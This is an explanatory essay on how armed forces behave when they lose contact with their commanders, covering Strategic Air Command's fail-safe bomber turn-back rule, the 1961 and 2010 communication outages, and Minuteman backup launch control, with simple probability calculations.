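# Fail-safe and fail-deadly defaults when armed forces lose contact with their controllers

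## What a default on lost contact is, and the two ways it can be wrong

Armed forces often operate far from their controller, the person or office entitled to give them orders. A missile crew may sit in a bunker half a continent from the president, and a drone may be miles beyond the front line while its pilot works from a cellar. The channel that carries orders out and reports back is called a link. Links break, and enemies try to break them. Every such force has a default, which is whatever it does when no valid order reaches it. The default may be a standing instruction, a timer in a flight computer or a lock on a warhead. A force has a default even if nobody has written one down, because the crew or the machine will still do something.

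A force that has heard nothing for an hour cannot tell why from the silence alone. Its radio may have broken, an enemy may be jamming the frequency, or the controller may have nothing to say. The controller may also have died in a decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leadership so that nobody can give an order.

The causes of lost contact can also overlap. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), separates attacks meant to cut an enemy's links from attacks that cut them as a side effect. On 11 September 2001 the hijackers targeted visible symbols of American power, not the telephone system. Even so, the president was at one point in the air and out of touch with the Pentagon, and the White House could not connect Vladimir Putin, who wanted to know why American forces were raising their alert. The attack did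 cause the loss of contact, but the president was alive and the response did not include a nuclear strike.

### The parts of a default

A default has four parts: a way to detect that contact has been lost, a waiting period, an action, and a signal that restores control.

Lost contact is hard to detect because a controller with no orders to give is also silent. One solution is to exchange routine messages, so that their absence indicates a problem. At F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, launch control centres send electronic queries to each missile to check its health and status, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 23 October 2010, the queries fell out of step and jammed one another, and the centres lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed Minuteman III intercontinental missiles. The official account in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk,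 2010) put the break at nearly 45 minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* attributes the failure to a circuit card installed badly during routine maintenance.

A force can lose contact for one purpose and keep it for another. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it never lost the ability to launch the Wyoming missiles. But Bruce Blair, a former launch officer quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that for most of an hour the control centres could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorised launch.

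A longer wait lets fewer harmless faults trigger the default, but it also gives an enemy who has killed the controller more time to destroy the force. The fault in Wyoming would have outlasted a half-hour limit but not a one-hour limit. Drone operators set an explicit limit, and they call the aircraft's state "lost link" once it has received no valid signal from its control station for that long.

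Restoring control takes a signal that the force can recognise as genuine. Bracken distinguishes a message that never arrives from one that arrives wrong, such as "don't fire" when the sender meant "fire", so a renewed signal is not enough by itself. The signal must also arrive while the force can still be controlled. Controllers can recall a bomber but not a ballistic missile, and American and Russian missiles carry no mechanism to destroy them in flight after a mistaken launch.

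### From shutting down to attacking

A force's possible actions on losing contact range from harmless to catastrophic. With a fail-safe default, a force that gets no fresh order stands down, returns or becomes harmless. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers in the Cold War, used the name for a 1958 rule that crews turn for home at a set point unless they received a "go" word. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes the rule to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A force may also hold its position, or raise its readiness without moving against anyone.

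The continuation default is further along the range. Under it, the force completes a task already ordered but starts no new one. A drone can work this way if it has terminal guidance, which is onboard steering that takes it to a chosen target over the last part of its flight. Pre-delegation is different: superiors authorize subordinates in advance to act if they can't reach anyone above them, but a person still has to judge whether to use that authority. The fail-deadly default is at the far end of the range. Under it, the force attacks in response to loss of contact, alone or with other signs of attack.

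Completing an attack that was already ordered can do the same damage as starting a new one, but in the first case the controller has chosen the target and approved the attack. The broken link removes only the chance to call it off. A force that starts a new attack treats the loss of contact as its order, although nobody has approved the attack.

Authority to fire also differs from the physical ability to fire. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, defines delegation as giving the people who hold nuclear weapons the ability to use them, with or without permission. By that test, a crew that is ordered never to fire on its own but has everything it needs to do so is fail-safe only in its orders. Locks partly close this gap. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear weapons handbook, states that American missile, submarine and bomber crews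 all need a code sent from outside before they can use their weapons. According to Narang, however, such locks delay use but cannot prevent it.

### The two errors

A default can be wrong in two ways. The force may act when the controller would not have wanted it to, or fail to act when the controller would have. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes the same two errors for a president who has warning of an attack but cannot be sure it is real. It would be a disaster to hold back out of uncertainty if the attack is real, or to launch missiles that nobody can recall if it is not. For a force out of contact, the question is slightly different, because it is whether the controller would want action rather than whether an attack is real. September 2001 shows that these two questions can have different answers.

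Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls this the always/never dilemma. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a nuclear state needs high assurance that it can always present a credible strike capability, even in the direst circumstances, and equally high assurance that no accidental or unauthorised use will ever occur (Feaver 2017, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*). According to the Department of Defense, insiders in the American nuclear establishment speak of the "always/never rule".

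The dilemma arises because a measure that helps one side of it can hurt the other. Feaver's example is pre-delegation. Giving lower ranks the authority to use weapons may defeat an enemy who plans to win by striking the leadership first, but it raises the risk that somebody confused in battle, or acting without authority, will use one. Feaver also separates a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent". In both cases, the force may stand down when it loses contact. It has failed safe if the cause was a blown fuse, and failed impotent if the cause was a bomb on the capital and the dead president would have wanted a reply. A system likely to fail impotent is dangerous even if no bomb ever falls, since a rival who believes that a first strike would leave the arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis.

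Tighter rules do not always do more to prevent accidental or unauthorized use. Feaver describes a paradox of control in which, as senior commanders restrict their subordinates more tightly, to the point where the subordinates may be unable to do their jobs, the subordinates have more reason to build workarounds that their superiors may not know about. The default in a manual is then a poor guide to what the crew will do.

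The Pentagon has set numerical limits for part of "never". Its design rules limit the chance of premature nuclear detonation, before the weapon receives its enabling signals, to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Those limits cover faults in the warhead, not a crew that fires in good faith on a wrong guess. On the "always" side, US Strategic Command asks the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit the weapon. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, notes that the results are secret and that the command leaves them out of its estimates of whether a weapon will arrive. In his hypothetical example, a missile works 90% of the time but the crew receives and acts on the order only 85% of the time, which gives a combined figure of 76.5%.

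The literature uses "positive control" in two conflicting senses. SAC's positive control launch was the turnaround procedure, in which bombers took off but went on to their targets only if they received a further order. Later writers, including Narang and Hayes, use the term to mean the assurance that weapons will work when ordered. Narang contrasts this with negative control, the devices and procedures that prevent unauthorised use, and classes a force that favours positive control as one that fails deadly when central orders stop. By his definitions, SAC's rule would be a negative control.

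### How sure a force must be before it acts

The two errors are rarely equally harmful, and their relative harm determines how confident a force that has lost contact should be that its controller would want an attack before it launches one. Let q be the probability that the controller would want an attack, given that the force has heard nothing. Let W be the loss from a wrong attack and M the loss from a missed one, with zero loss for the two correct outcomes.

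If the force acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is (1 − q)W. If it holds back, it is wrong with probability q, and its expected loss is qM. Acting is better only when

(1 − q)W < qM, which rearranges to **q > W/(W + M)**.

The value q must exceed for the force to act depends only on the ratio of the losses. If the losses are equal, the force should act when action is more likely to be wanted than not. If a wrong attack is 99 times as bad as a missed one (W = 99, M = 1), q must exceed 0.99.

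People can argue for very different ratios. A nuclear attack launched on a false belief starts an unnecessary war, while retaliating for a real attack would undo little of the damage. That favours a high W. Feaver's point about a rival's incentives favours a high M, but it also shows a limit of the formula, which treats the chance of attack as fixed even though the default may change it. States seem to weigh the errors differently. Narang judges that China would rather risk its force failing safe than hand over the ability to use it before a war is far advanced. Pakistan, facing a stronger Indian army, probably keeps tight central control in peacetime and gives up much of it early in a crisis, because it cannot risk having a force that fails impotent.

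The ratio also depends on what the force does by default. Sending a surveillance drone home by mistake wastes only a flight, so W is small and a low q is enough. Launching a missile by mistake makes W very large, so q must be very high.

### How little silence proves

To illustrate how small q can be when silence is the only evidence, suppose that an attack comes on one day in a million, that the link goes silent in 90% of attacks, and that a fault silences it on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, attacks would cause an average of 0.9 days of silence and faults would cause about 1,000. Attacks therefore account for 0.9/1,000.9 of silent days, so q is about 0.0009, even if the controller would want a reply to every attack.

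In this calculation, silence raises the odds of an attack 900-fold, but the odds started so low that they are still only about one in 1,100. A force would be right to act on silence only if failing to respond to a real attack were more than 1,100 times as bad as responding to one that never happened.

Other assumptions give other answers. Each line below keeps the 90% figure.

| Illustrative case | Chance of attack per day | Chance of innocent silence per day | q |
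|---|---|---|---|
| One link, quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 |
| Two independent links both silent, quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.47 |
| One link, severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.47 |
| Two independent links both silent, severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

The last line is above the 0.99 threshold, and it resembles the situation that officers at SAC headquarters in Omaha believed they faced before dawn on 24 November 1961. A signal board showed that something had gone wrong with the radars that watched the Arctic for missiles. When the officers tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado, those lines were dead too. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) reported that both an attack and an accidental failure seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its peak, but intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations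 for a strike, and duplicate circuits were supposed to make a simultaneous failure impossible. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, ordered the alert bombers to the runways. The lines came back after a little more than four minutes.

The links had never been independent, because the backup lines all ran together at one point. The Union of Concerned Scientists traces the failure to a single AT&T switch in Colorado. AT&T had assured the government that the circuits were redundant. If one shared switch fails on one day in 1,000, the second link adds nothing, and the 0.999 in the table falls to 0.47. Power's order was sensible for a commander who could not tell which case he was in, because bombers on a runway can taxi back and being wrong would do little harm.

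Nobody outside the armed forces can replace the illustrative outage rate with a measured one. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, testified in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. A system that averaged one outage per 1,000 days would still have about a 44% chance of matching that record. Smaller breaks do recur. Pessin (2010) reported in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* that the type of part suspected in the Wyoming failure had also failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s.

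The 90% figure is even less certain. Hayes repeats the point, made in 1987 by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, that contact changes over time during an attack. Aircraft carrying relays fly in and out of range, batteries run down, and some links come back, so no single percentage can describe contact under attack. The length of a silence therefore matters too. If only one in ten outages not caused by attack lasts an hour, but silences caused by attack do last that long, then an hour without contact raises q in quiet times from 0.0009 to about 0.009, which is still far below 0.99.

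To raise the probability of an attack from 0.0009 to 0.99, a force would need further evidence that is about 110,000 times as likely if there is an attack as if there is not. This is a reason to make a fail-deadly default depend on more than lost contact. The designers of the Soviet Perimeter system did this by adding sensors for nuclear explosions. Added sensors help only to the extent that they do not share a fault with the communications link or with one another.

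A continuation default applies when the controller has already ordered the attack, in this case a minute ago, and the only uncertainty is whether he would have cancelled it since. If controllers cancel one attack in 200 during the final minute, and the link fails no more often in those cases than in the rest, then q, the probability that he would not have cancelled, is 0.995, and the force may complete the attack even at a threshold of 0.99. q falls as the order ages, or if the people at the target have changed since the controller last saw it.

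## Strategic Air Command bombers that turned back without a second order

SAC adopted its turn-back rule because its commanders feared losing the bombers on the ground. For its first ten years, the command had flown from bases that no enemy could easily reach. According to SAC's history of its alert force, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), Soviet hydrogen bombs, a growing Soviet bomber fleet and work on long-range missiles ended that safety in the mid-1950s. General Thomas Power, who took charge of SAC in mid-1957, put the first bombers on ground alert that October. Armed aircraft stood at the ends of runways, and their crews had to be able to take off within 15 minutes. The share of SAC's bombers and tankers on alert rose from 11% in 1957 to a third in 1960 and half in July 1961.

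### Little warning and slow decisions

After the first Soviet intercontinental missile test, in 1957, even 15 minutes could be too long. Future warning might last minutes instead of hours, and leaders still needed time to decide and messages needed time to travel. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), describes how SAC concluded that its bombers might have to take off before anyone had ordered an attack. SAC wanted to spend only 90 seconds of the 15 minutes on passing the alarm to its bases. In mid-1958, daily tests of the "red telephone" that carried the alarm still revealed many malfunctions.

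In memorandum CSAFM-72-58 to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, listed three weaknesses: poor early warning from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command; no quick way to reach a decision; and no authority to launch the alert force. He proposed separating the take-off from the attack. Bombers could leave on a doubtful warning because taking off did not commit them to attack, and that decision could wait until they were well on their way.

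White told the Joint Chiefs, without asking their permission, that he had instructed Power on 1 March 1958 to launch the alert force automatically under this rule in a "defense emergency". One web copy of the memorandum, U.S. Air Force's *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force* (1956), gives its date as 10 March 1956. This must be an error, because the memorandum mentions the 1958 instruction.

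### From take-off to the turning point

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the procedure in 1958. If radar operators saw shapes they could not identify, SAC declared an alert. Power or a deputy, in the underground command post near Omaha, chose one of scores of prepared war plans and sent the order to any or all of about 70 bases. The alert crews took off toward their targets without knowing whether they were flying a test or going to war.

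Before take-off, each crew learned the point on its route where it had to turn back unless it had received the "go" word. This point varied with the mission and lay outside enemy territory. On the way to that point, the crew listened for the word. In SAC's tests, headquarters sent the word through the Air Force's worldwide radio network to ground stations along the routes, which passed it on when a bomber made contact.

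If a Strategic Air Command bomber crew reached its designated point without receiving a second order to proceed, it turned for home without having to be recalled. It did so whether its radio had broken, the frequency was jammed, or the president had decided against war. Time magazine traced the name "Fail Safe" to the engineering principle that designers must plan for the failure of any device that can fail, which had long been used in aircraft design and around dangerous machinery.

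A crew that did hear the word still had to confirm the order with its base command, cross-check the message and the frequency in case an enemy had sent a decoy, and wait for a further confirming order. In normal circumstances only the president could give the final order, which Power would relay. If the president was unable to act, a group of senior officials in Washington could give it. SAC could recall a bomber even after it had passed the turning point, until it released its bombs.

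### The bombers that would miss the order

White told the Joint Chiefs that the "go" word had reached 95% of the aircraft in recent tests, and that better equipment should bring the figure close to 100%. At 95%, if the president ordered 100 bombers to attack, 5 would turn back because they had not received the order. If damage or jamming cut delivery to 70%, 30 would turn back.

Wainstein and colleagues report a lower success rate. In a trial code-named NOAHS ARK, from November 1957 to January 1958, crews flew along 12 general routes and tried to receive the "go" code before their turning points. They succeeded on 50 of 65 missions, or 77%. At that rate, 23 of every 100 bombers would turn back. The main causes of failure were poor crew briefing and shortcomings in the supporting ground facilities. The two figures may not conflict, because White counted aircraft and a mission could include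 more than one. Both figures come from peacetime flights, when the transmitters were not under attack.

The confirming order that Time describes made a mistaken attack less likely, but it also added a second radio message that could fail to arrive. The figures below assume that each message arrives with the same probability and that one failure does not make the other more likely.

| Chance that each message arrives | Bombers in 100 that turn back if one message is enough | Bombers in 100 that turn back if two are needed |
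|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 10 |
| 77% | 23 | 41 |
| 70% | 30 | 51 |

An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across bombers and orders. A 5% rate could mean that five bombers in every 100 miss every order, or that all 100 miss one order in 20. Suppose planners send two bombers against one target. Both turn back one time in 400 if their radios fail independently, but one time in 20 if the only fault is at a ground station they both depend on.

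Power knew that his radios were weak, and he liked to say that without communications all he commanded was his desk. In October 1957 he wrote that it would be "next to impossible" to redirect the bombers by high-frequency radio once they had left. He wanted money for a new system, and Wainstein and colleagues think he was probably overstating his case. By March 1960 SAC had the new system, with four ground stations using single side band, a form of radio that carried voices further and more clearly. But nuclear explosions could black out the signals, and the transmitters stood unprotected at fixed sites. Because the bombers turned back unless they received a second order, an enemy who silenced the transmitters and any back-up could have sent bombers home without shooting at them.

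### Positive control and the airborne alert

The name "positive control" gradually came into use. Wainstein and colleagues call the rule tested in NOAHS ARK both "positive control" and "Fail Safe", and they give no date for a change. White and the press were using "Fail Safe" in 1958. By the early 1960s, SAC's usual term was "positive control".

SAC also applied the rule to bombers already in the air. Burr (2010), introducing a set of Air Force films for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the first trial, Head Start. From September to December 1958, B-52s from Loring Air Force Base in Maine flew a route over Canada and Greenland, refuelling on the way. President Eisenhower did not let them carry nuclear weapons until mid-October. Headquarters sent the crews frequent coded radio messages, known as Foxtrot messages, that needed no answer. The crews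 stayed on their route unless they received a message marked "no test", which would have committed them to combat.

Under the original rule, a crew expected only one message, which might never come, so it could not tell whether headquarters was silent or its own receiver was broken. The frequent messages dealt with this weakness by showing crews throughout the day that their radios worked. If the messages stopped, a crew might have time to fix its radio.

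Power turned these trials into the airborne alert known as Chrome Dome, whose main phase ran from 1961 to 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. A bomber in the air could survive an attack on its base, so it did not depend on 15 minutes of warning. But armed bombers could crash even without a false order, and two did, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive material. SAC stopped the flights soon after the second crash. SAC's history gives rising costs and the arrival of dependable missiles as further reasons. Bombers remained on ground alert until September 1991.

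### Why missiles could not use the rule

White expected missiles to make the problem worse. They would arrive so fast that the United States would have little time to decide, and he predicted that the new warning radars would pick up false targets. He argued that no sensible commander would launch missiles on such a warning, since nobody could turn them back if the warning proved false. But a bomber took hours to reach its target, and its crew could listen, check and turn round.

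The first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, had been working for only a few days when the moon rose over the horizon on 5 October 1960 and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that the staff treated the alarm as false because the system predicted no impacts. Electrical interference from passing vehicles and fragments of satellites caused more false alarms before engineers dealt with them.

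The missiles would therefore have to wait. *Strategic Command and Control Systems, 1958-1963*, an Air Force history (Berger, 1964), recounts that Power guessed in 1958 that nobody would launch them without definite proof of aggression, perhaps as drastic as enemy warheads exploding. In 1960 the Winter Study Group, which the Air Force had set up to examine its control systems, rejected a strategy of firing quickly on warning. The group saw too great a risk that the warning would never come, or that the United States would "retaliate" for an attack that had not happened. The government chose to build missile sites that could survive a first strike, using concrete and distance to give leaders the time to decide that they gained with bombers by putting them in the air.

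### The Soviet complaint of 1958

In 1958 the Soviet Union charged in the UN Security Council that American bombers carrying nuclear weapons were flying toward its borders. According to Time, the charge was based on a report by Frank Bartholomew, the president of United Press, about a SAC flight that the magazine called imaginary.

The American government denied the charge on the grounds that, according to Time, no SAC bomber sent up because of unidentified radar signals had ever reached its turning point. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the procedure foolproof.

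Washington could truthfully deny that a false alarm had ever brought a bomber as far as its turning point, but SAC constantly scrambled its bombers, on tests and on real alerts, and the crews set out toward those points. Time also reported that the United States had deliberately put alert crews in the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 so that they would appear on Soviet long-range radar. Moscow could still object to armed aircraft setting out in its direction. The turn-back rule addressed the fear that a crew would attack by mistake, but it did little to reassure a government that had to watch the bombers approach and trust that the crews would follow the rule.

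### Four minutes in November 1961

On 24 November 1961, SAC lost contact with NORAD and the missile-warning radars. Only two radar sites were in operation at the time, at Thule and at Clear in Alaska. Some later accounts say that three went silent, but the third, at Fylingdales in England, did not begin operating until September 1963.

The layout of the links explains how sites thousands of miles apart could lose contact at the same time. Air Defense Command's history describes two separate routes for the data from Clear. One was a chain of microwave relays that roughly followed the Alaska Highway through Canada. The other used an undersea cable and commercial telephone lines through California. Both ended at Colorado Springs, where NORAD's display centre passed the radar picture on to Omaha, so having two routes did not protect SAC against a break there.

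Accounts of the fault differ. Disaster-Wise's *Defcon Diaries* (2014), a blog's list of nuclear alerts, attributes it to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. Mental Floss' *7 Close Calls Nuclear Age* attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station. The Pentagon declined to disclose the exact cause when the story came out in 1962, so neither version has official support.

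How the silence ended is also a little uncertain. Fryklund reported in a newspaper that once the lines came back, it was quickly clear that nobody had attacked the radars. Disaster-Wise adds that SAC used short-wave radio to establish that there had been no attack. Both may be true. SAC was also setting up another way to check. Under the airborne alert that began that month, two bombers a day watched over the Thule station, and their crews could tell a dead telephone line from a destroyed radar.

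As a precaution, the bombers that Power had sent to the runways kept moving after the lines came back. Half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off 12½ minutes after his first order. If he had ordered them up, almost all could have been in the air by then, and they would have turned back unless a further order reached them. Fryklund reported that leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before a final "go". No bomber left the ground, so the turn-back rule was not tested. The rule may still have affected Power's actions, because a commander who knows he can launch later without starting a war has less reason to rush.

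The Pentagon kept the episode secret for four months because it wanted to fix the fault before an enemy could exploit it, and because it feared the public would wrongly conclude that an error had nearly started a war.

### A false order or a misread launch

The rule that bombers turned back without a second order kept a loss of contact from leading to an attack, but it gave much less protection against a forged or mistaken attack order. To forge one, an enemy would have had to imitate the code, the frequency and the confirming order, and had no obvious reason to try. A mistake inside SAC was the more plausible danger. In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, attack orders go out to the bombers by accident.

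Once a crew has accepted a "go" order, its default is no longer fail-safe, and it flies on unless a recall reaches it. Suppose that headquarters sends 100 bombers a false order that passes every check, then discovers the mistake and recalls them, and that each message has a 95% chance of reaching each bomber. Five bombers miss the first order and turn back. Of the 95 that go on, about five miss the recall and continue to their targets. If the chance is 70%, about 21 continue. The true number could be lower if bombers with bad radios missed both messages. It could also be much higher, because the bombers would be closer to Soviet jammers by the time of the recall.

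The rule also depended on crews obeying it, because nothing in the aircraft forced a crew that heard nothing to turn round as ordered. Around 1963 the Air Force made the film *SAC Command Post* to answer *Fail-Safe* and Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, and its makers stressed that crew members had to act together to carry out an attack order. Burr points out that the film leaves out how far crews could have used their weapons on their own. He cites Major Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic lock to stop its crew from arming and dropping the bombs, and was amazed in hindsight at the total reliance on their integrity.

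The harder objection to answer is that the Soviet Union could have mistaken a launch for an attack. White wrote that a launch on a false alarm would put part of the force in the air "without the slightest risk". That was true only of the risk that American crews would attack by mistake. Soviet radar operators could not have known that the bombers would turn back without a second order, and Soviet commanders might have readied or launched their own bombers. To SAC, those preparations would have looked like proof that the original alarm was real.

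Bombers were slow, so this was less dangerous than it would have been with missiles. For an hour or more, each side could have watched, telephoned and waited for the other's aircraft to turn. Launching the bombers was still riskier than leaving them where they were. It also left the force less ready, since bombers returning from a false alarm needed fuel and rested crews before they could go again.

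SAC continued to take smaller steps first. On 3 and 6 June 1980, NORAD computers gave false warnings of attack, and a failed 46-cent chip was the suspected cause. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, SAC began routine measures to protect its forces, and the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for take-off. Radars and other sensors showed nothing unusual, so the aircraft stayed on the ground and commanders called off the alert.

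### What the president gained

Positive control let a president launch the bombers on a doubtful warning without committing them to attack, because they would turn back unless he sent a second order. Without that rule, he would have had to choose between ordering an attack and leaving the bombers where an enemy might destroy them. Fairly weak evidence could justify a take-off, since a mistaken one would waste fuel and alarm the Soviet Union. The president could demand much stronger evidence before ordering an attack, because a mistaken one would start a nuclear war, and he could use the flying time to get that evidence.

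The arrangement also increased Power's authority. Under White's instruction of March 1958, Power could launch nuclear-armed bombers in an emergency before the president had decided anything. The president still decided whether they would attack, but he might have had to do so with the bombers already in the air and the Soviet Union already reacting.

If an attack had killed the president and cut SAC's radios, the surviving bombers would have turned back, just as they would after a false alarm. SAC's main solution was to add another way to send the attack order. From July 1960 it kept a command post aircraft on alert near Omaha, and from February 1961 it kept one in the air at all times, with a general on board who could launch the alert force under positive control and relay the "go" code. He could take over the duties of SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, only if he could reach neither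 SAC headquarters nor the headquarters of its subordinate air forces. A surviving leader would still have needed the authority to order the attack, which Eisenhower had secretly arranged in part by delegating it in advance.

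## Minuteman missiles that wait, and the substitutes who may order them to launch

A Minuteman missile has no crew and can stay in its silo for years, whereas a bomber crew that heard nothing had to act before its fuel ran out. Two officers in an underground launch control centre miles away normally monitor ten missiles through buried cables and send the command to fire. The Minuteman went on alert in 1962, making it an early example of an unmanned weapon that could lose contact with its controllers. Its default is fail-safe, meaning that it stays in its silo unless it receives a valid launch command.

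Missiles that wait for an order are of little use to a president who wants to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the launch centres, or to a country whose president is dead. The United States therefore put a second set of launch controls in aircraft, and secretly authorised a few commanders to order nuclear attacks if they could not reach the president.

### Two keys and a second vote

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure at Delta One, a Cold War centre that the agency now preserves. The president's order arrived as a coded message over a loudspeaker. Two officers checked it, took their keys from a locked safe and turned them in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. Even then, the missiles needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

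The distance between the switches guards against one disloyal officer, and requiring a second centre's vote guards against a disloyal pair. In war, the last surviving centre would have no other centre to vote with it, but an aircraft can supply the second vote.

The former launch officer Bruce Blair described a further safeguard in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*. After an illicit launch command, the missiles would wait for a short period so that crews could cancel it. If no cancellation came, they would accept the command. Neither Blair nor the National Park Service explains how this wait fits with the second vote. If Blair is right, a missile that loses contact stays put if it has received no command, but may launch if it has already received an illicit one, because crews can't cancel it.

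### A hundred centres and a thousand missiles

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building enough accurate missiles to threaten the Minuteman force. SAC's planners saw that an enemy could disable the force without hitting all 1,000 silos, because 100 launch centres controlled the missiles. In principle, 100 warheads could have left 1,000 undamaged missiles with nobody to fire them (Kuehn, 2017, *ALCS celebrates 50 years*).

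SAC's answer was the Airborne Launch Control System, which lets a crew in an aircraft send commands by radio straight to the silos. It grew out of a plan to use SAC's airborne command post, Looking Glass, to launch rockets that would broadcast emergency orders. SAC extended the idea to the whole Minuteman force and modified every site to receive commands from the air. An airborne crew launched a test missile from California on 17 April 1967, and the system became operational on 31 May. To be sure of stopping the Minutemen, an enemy now had to destroy the silos as well as the launch centres, which raised the number of targets from 100 to 1,100.

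Three aircraft stood ready on the ground to cover five of the six missile bases, and Looking Glass, always in the air, covered the sixth. According to the National Park Service's *The Airborne Command Post System*, the command aircraft had priority over nuclear-armed aircraft for take-off in an emergency. SAC preferred to delay some of its bombers rather than lose the means to command the rest of the force.

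The continuous flights ended in July 1990. Navy E-6B aircraft took over the task in 1998, and in 2017 at least one was on alert around the clock with a launch crew. An aircraft on a runway must take off before the enemy's warheads arrive, so the backup depends on warning of an attack, as the bombers did in 1958.

The aircraft can replace a destroyed launch centre, but its crew, too, may launch missiles only when ordered to. AFCEA's *Modernizing the Airborne Nuclear Launch System* describes how the aircraft receives launch orders from the command authorities and how the system authenticates them before passing them to the silos.

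### The evidence for a timer

A timer may determine when a missile accepts commands from an aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes a 2020 Air Force Magazine article, which said that crews must send what amounts to a "stand-down" order every six hours. If they do not answer the prompt within ten minutes, the article said, the missiles start checking for a launch command from an aircraft.

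This is not an automatic trigger, although many readers took it for one. The War Zone points out that a missile would still need a valid launch code from outside. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, said that any other launch centre could answer the prompt and that an unanswered prompt led only to more inquiries. He also said that no command aircraft was in the air to respond.

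The public evidence that a timer governs the handover rests on two sentences in a magazine. Air Force Magazine reported that the switch happens in the missile, while The War Zone reports that it happens in the launch centre's equipment. Kuehn, an officer in the squadron that trains the airborne launch crews, wrote a detailed history of the system that does not mention a timer. One may well exist, but no official document cited in these accounts confirms it.

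If the timer works as reported, it changes whose command the missile will accept, but the missile still needs a command to launch. This makes retaliation more likely to succeed but the system somewhat less secure, because an intruder might imitate the extra channel. In 2010, one of Blair's fears was that somebody could hack into the radio receivers that the silos keep tuned to the backup aircraft.

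### Fifty missiles out of contact

In October 2010, F.E. Warren Air Force Base lost contact with all 50 missiles of the 319th Missile Squadron, a ninth of the American land-based force. The squadron's five launch centres share a network and take turns to send their queries. One centre transmitted out of turn, a spokesman said in Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (2010), and the crews began to receive information that they could not verify.

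The crews isolated the problem in about 45 minutes and switched control of all 50 missiles to a single centre, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Four of the five centres soon rejoined the network, and the Air Force kept the fifth offline for study. Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, head of Air Force Global Strike Command, confirmed in the magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* that contact returned once the crews shut down the faulty centre.

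Early press reports blamed a power failure, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), but the Air Force said there had been none. At first engineers could not tell whether the suspect circuit card was faulty or badly installed, a spokesman said in the Associated Press' *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch*.

Security forces with television cameras took several hours to check all 50 sites. They found no damage or sign of sabotage, and the missiles had done nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* stressed that the missiles could not have launched themselves, and that airborne command centres could have launched them if necessary. Nobody made those aircraft ready, because the country was not at war.

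Losing contact with fifty missiles at once was unusual. John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, told a panel reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 300 day-long shifts he had lost contact with an individual missile "maybe three or four times". The fifty missiles lost contact together because they shared a network that one bad component could jam. SAC's lines in 1961 had a similar weakness because they all ran through one point.

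Blair feared that a rogue crew could have sent an unauthorised launch command just before the break in contact, or that an intruder could have sent one during it. The procedure for such a break is to send teams to every silo to insert safety pins that physically prevent a launch. Blair thought the teams could not have finished before the missiles' waiting period ran out, and the inspection took hours, which supports his view.

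He called this a remote, worst-case scenario. An intruder would also have needed the unlock codes, but Blair said the military had failed to protect these in the past. In his 1993 example, careless handling gave unauthorised people on an airborne command post access to the code book. The missiles are also aimed at open ocean in peacetime, so an intruder would have had to retarget them, though Blair thought that would take only a few keystrokes. The loss of contact is good evidence that the missiles stay inert when they receive no signals, but it did not test how they would respond to a false command.

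### Authority given in advance

None of this equipment helps unless someone entitled to order an attack is alive and within reach. President Eisenhower began to deal with that problem on 18 April 1956, when he approved the use of nuclear weapons in air defence under specified conditions. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* dates a wider authorisation to 22 May 1957. A draft from that February, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president at once.

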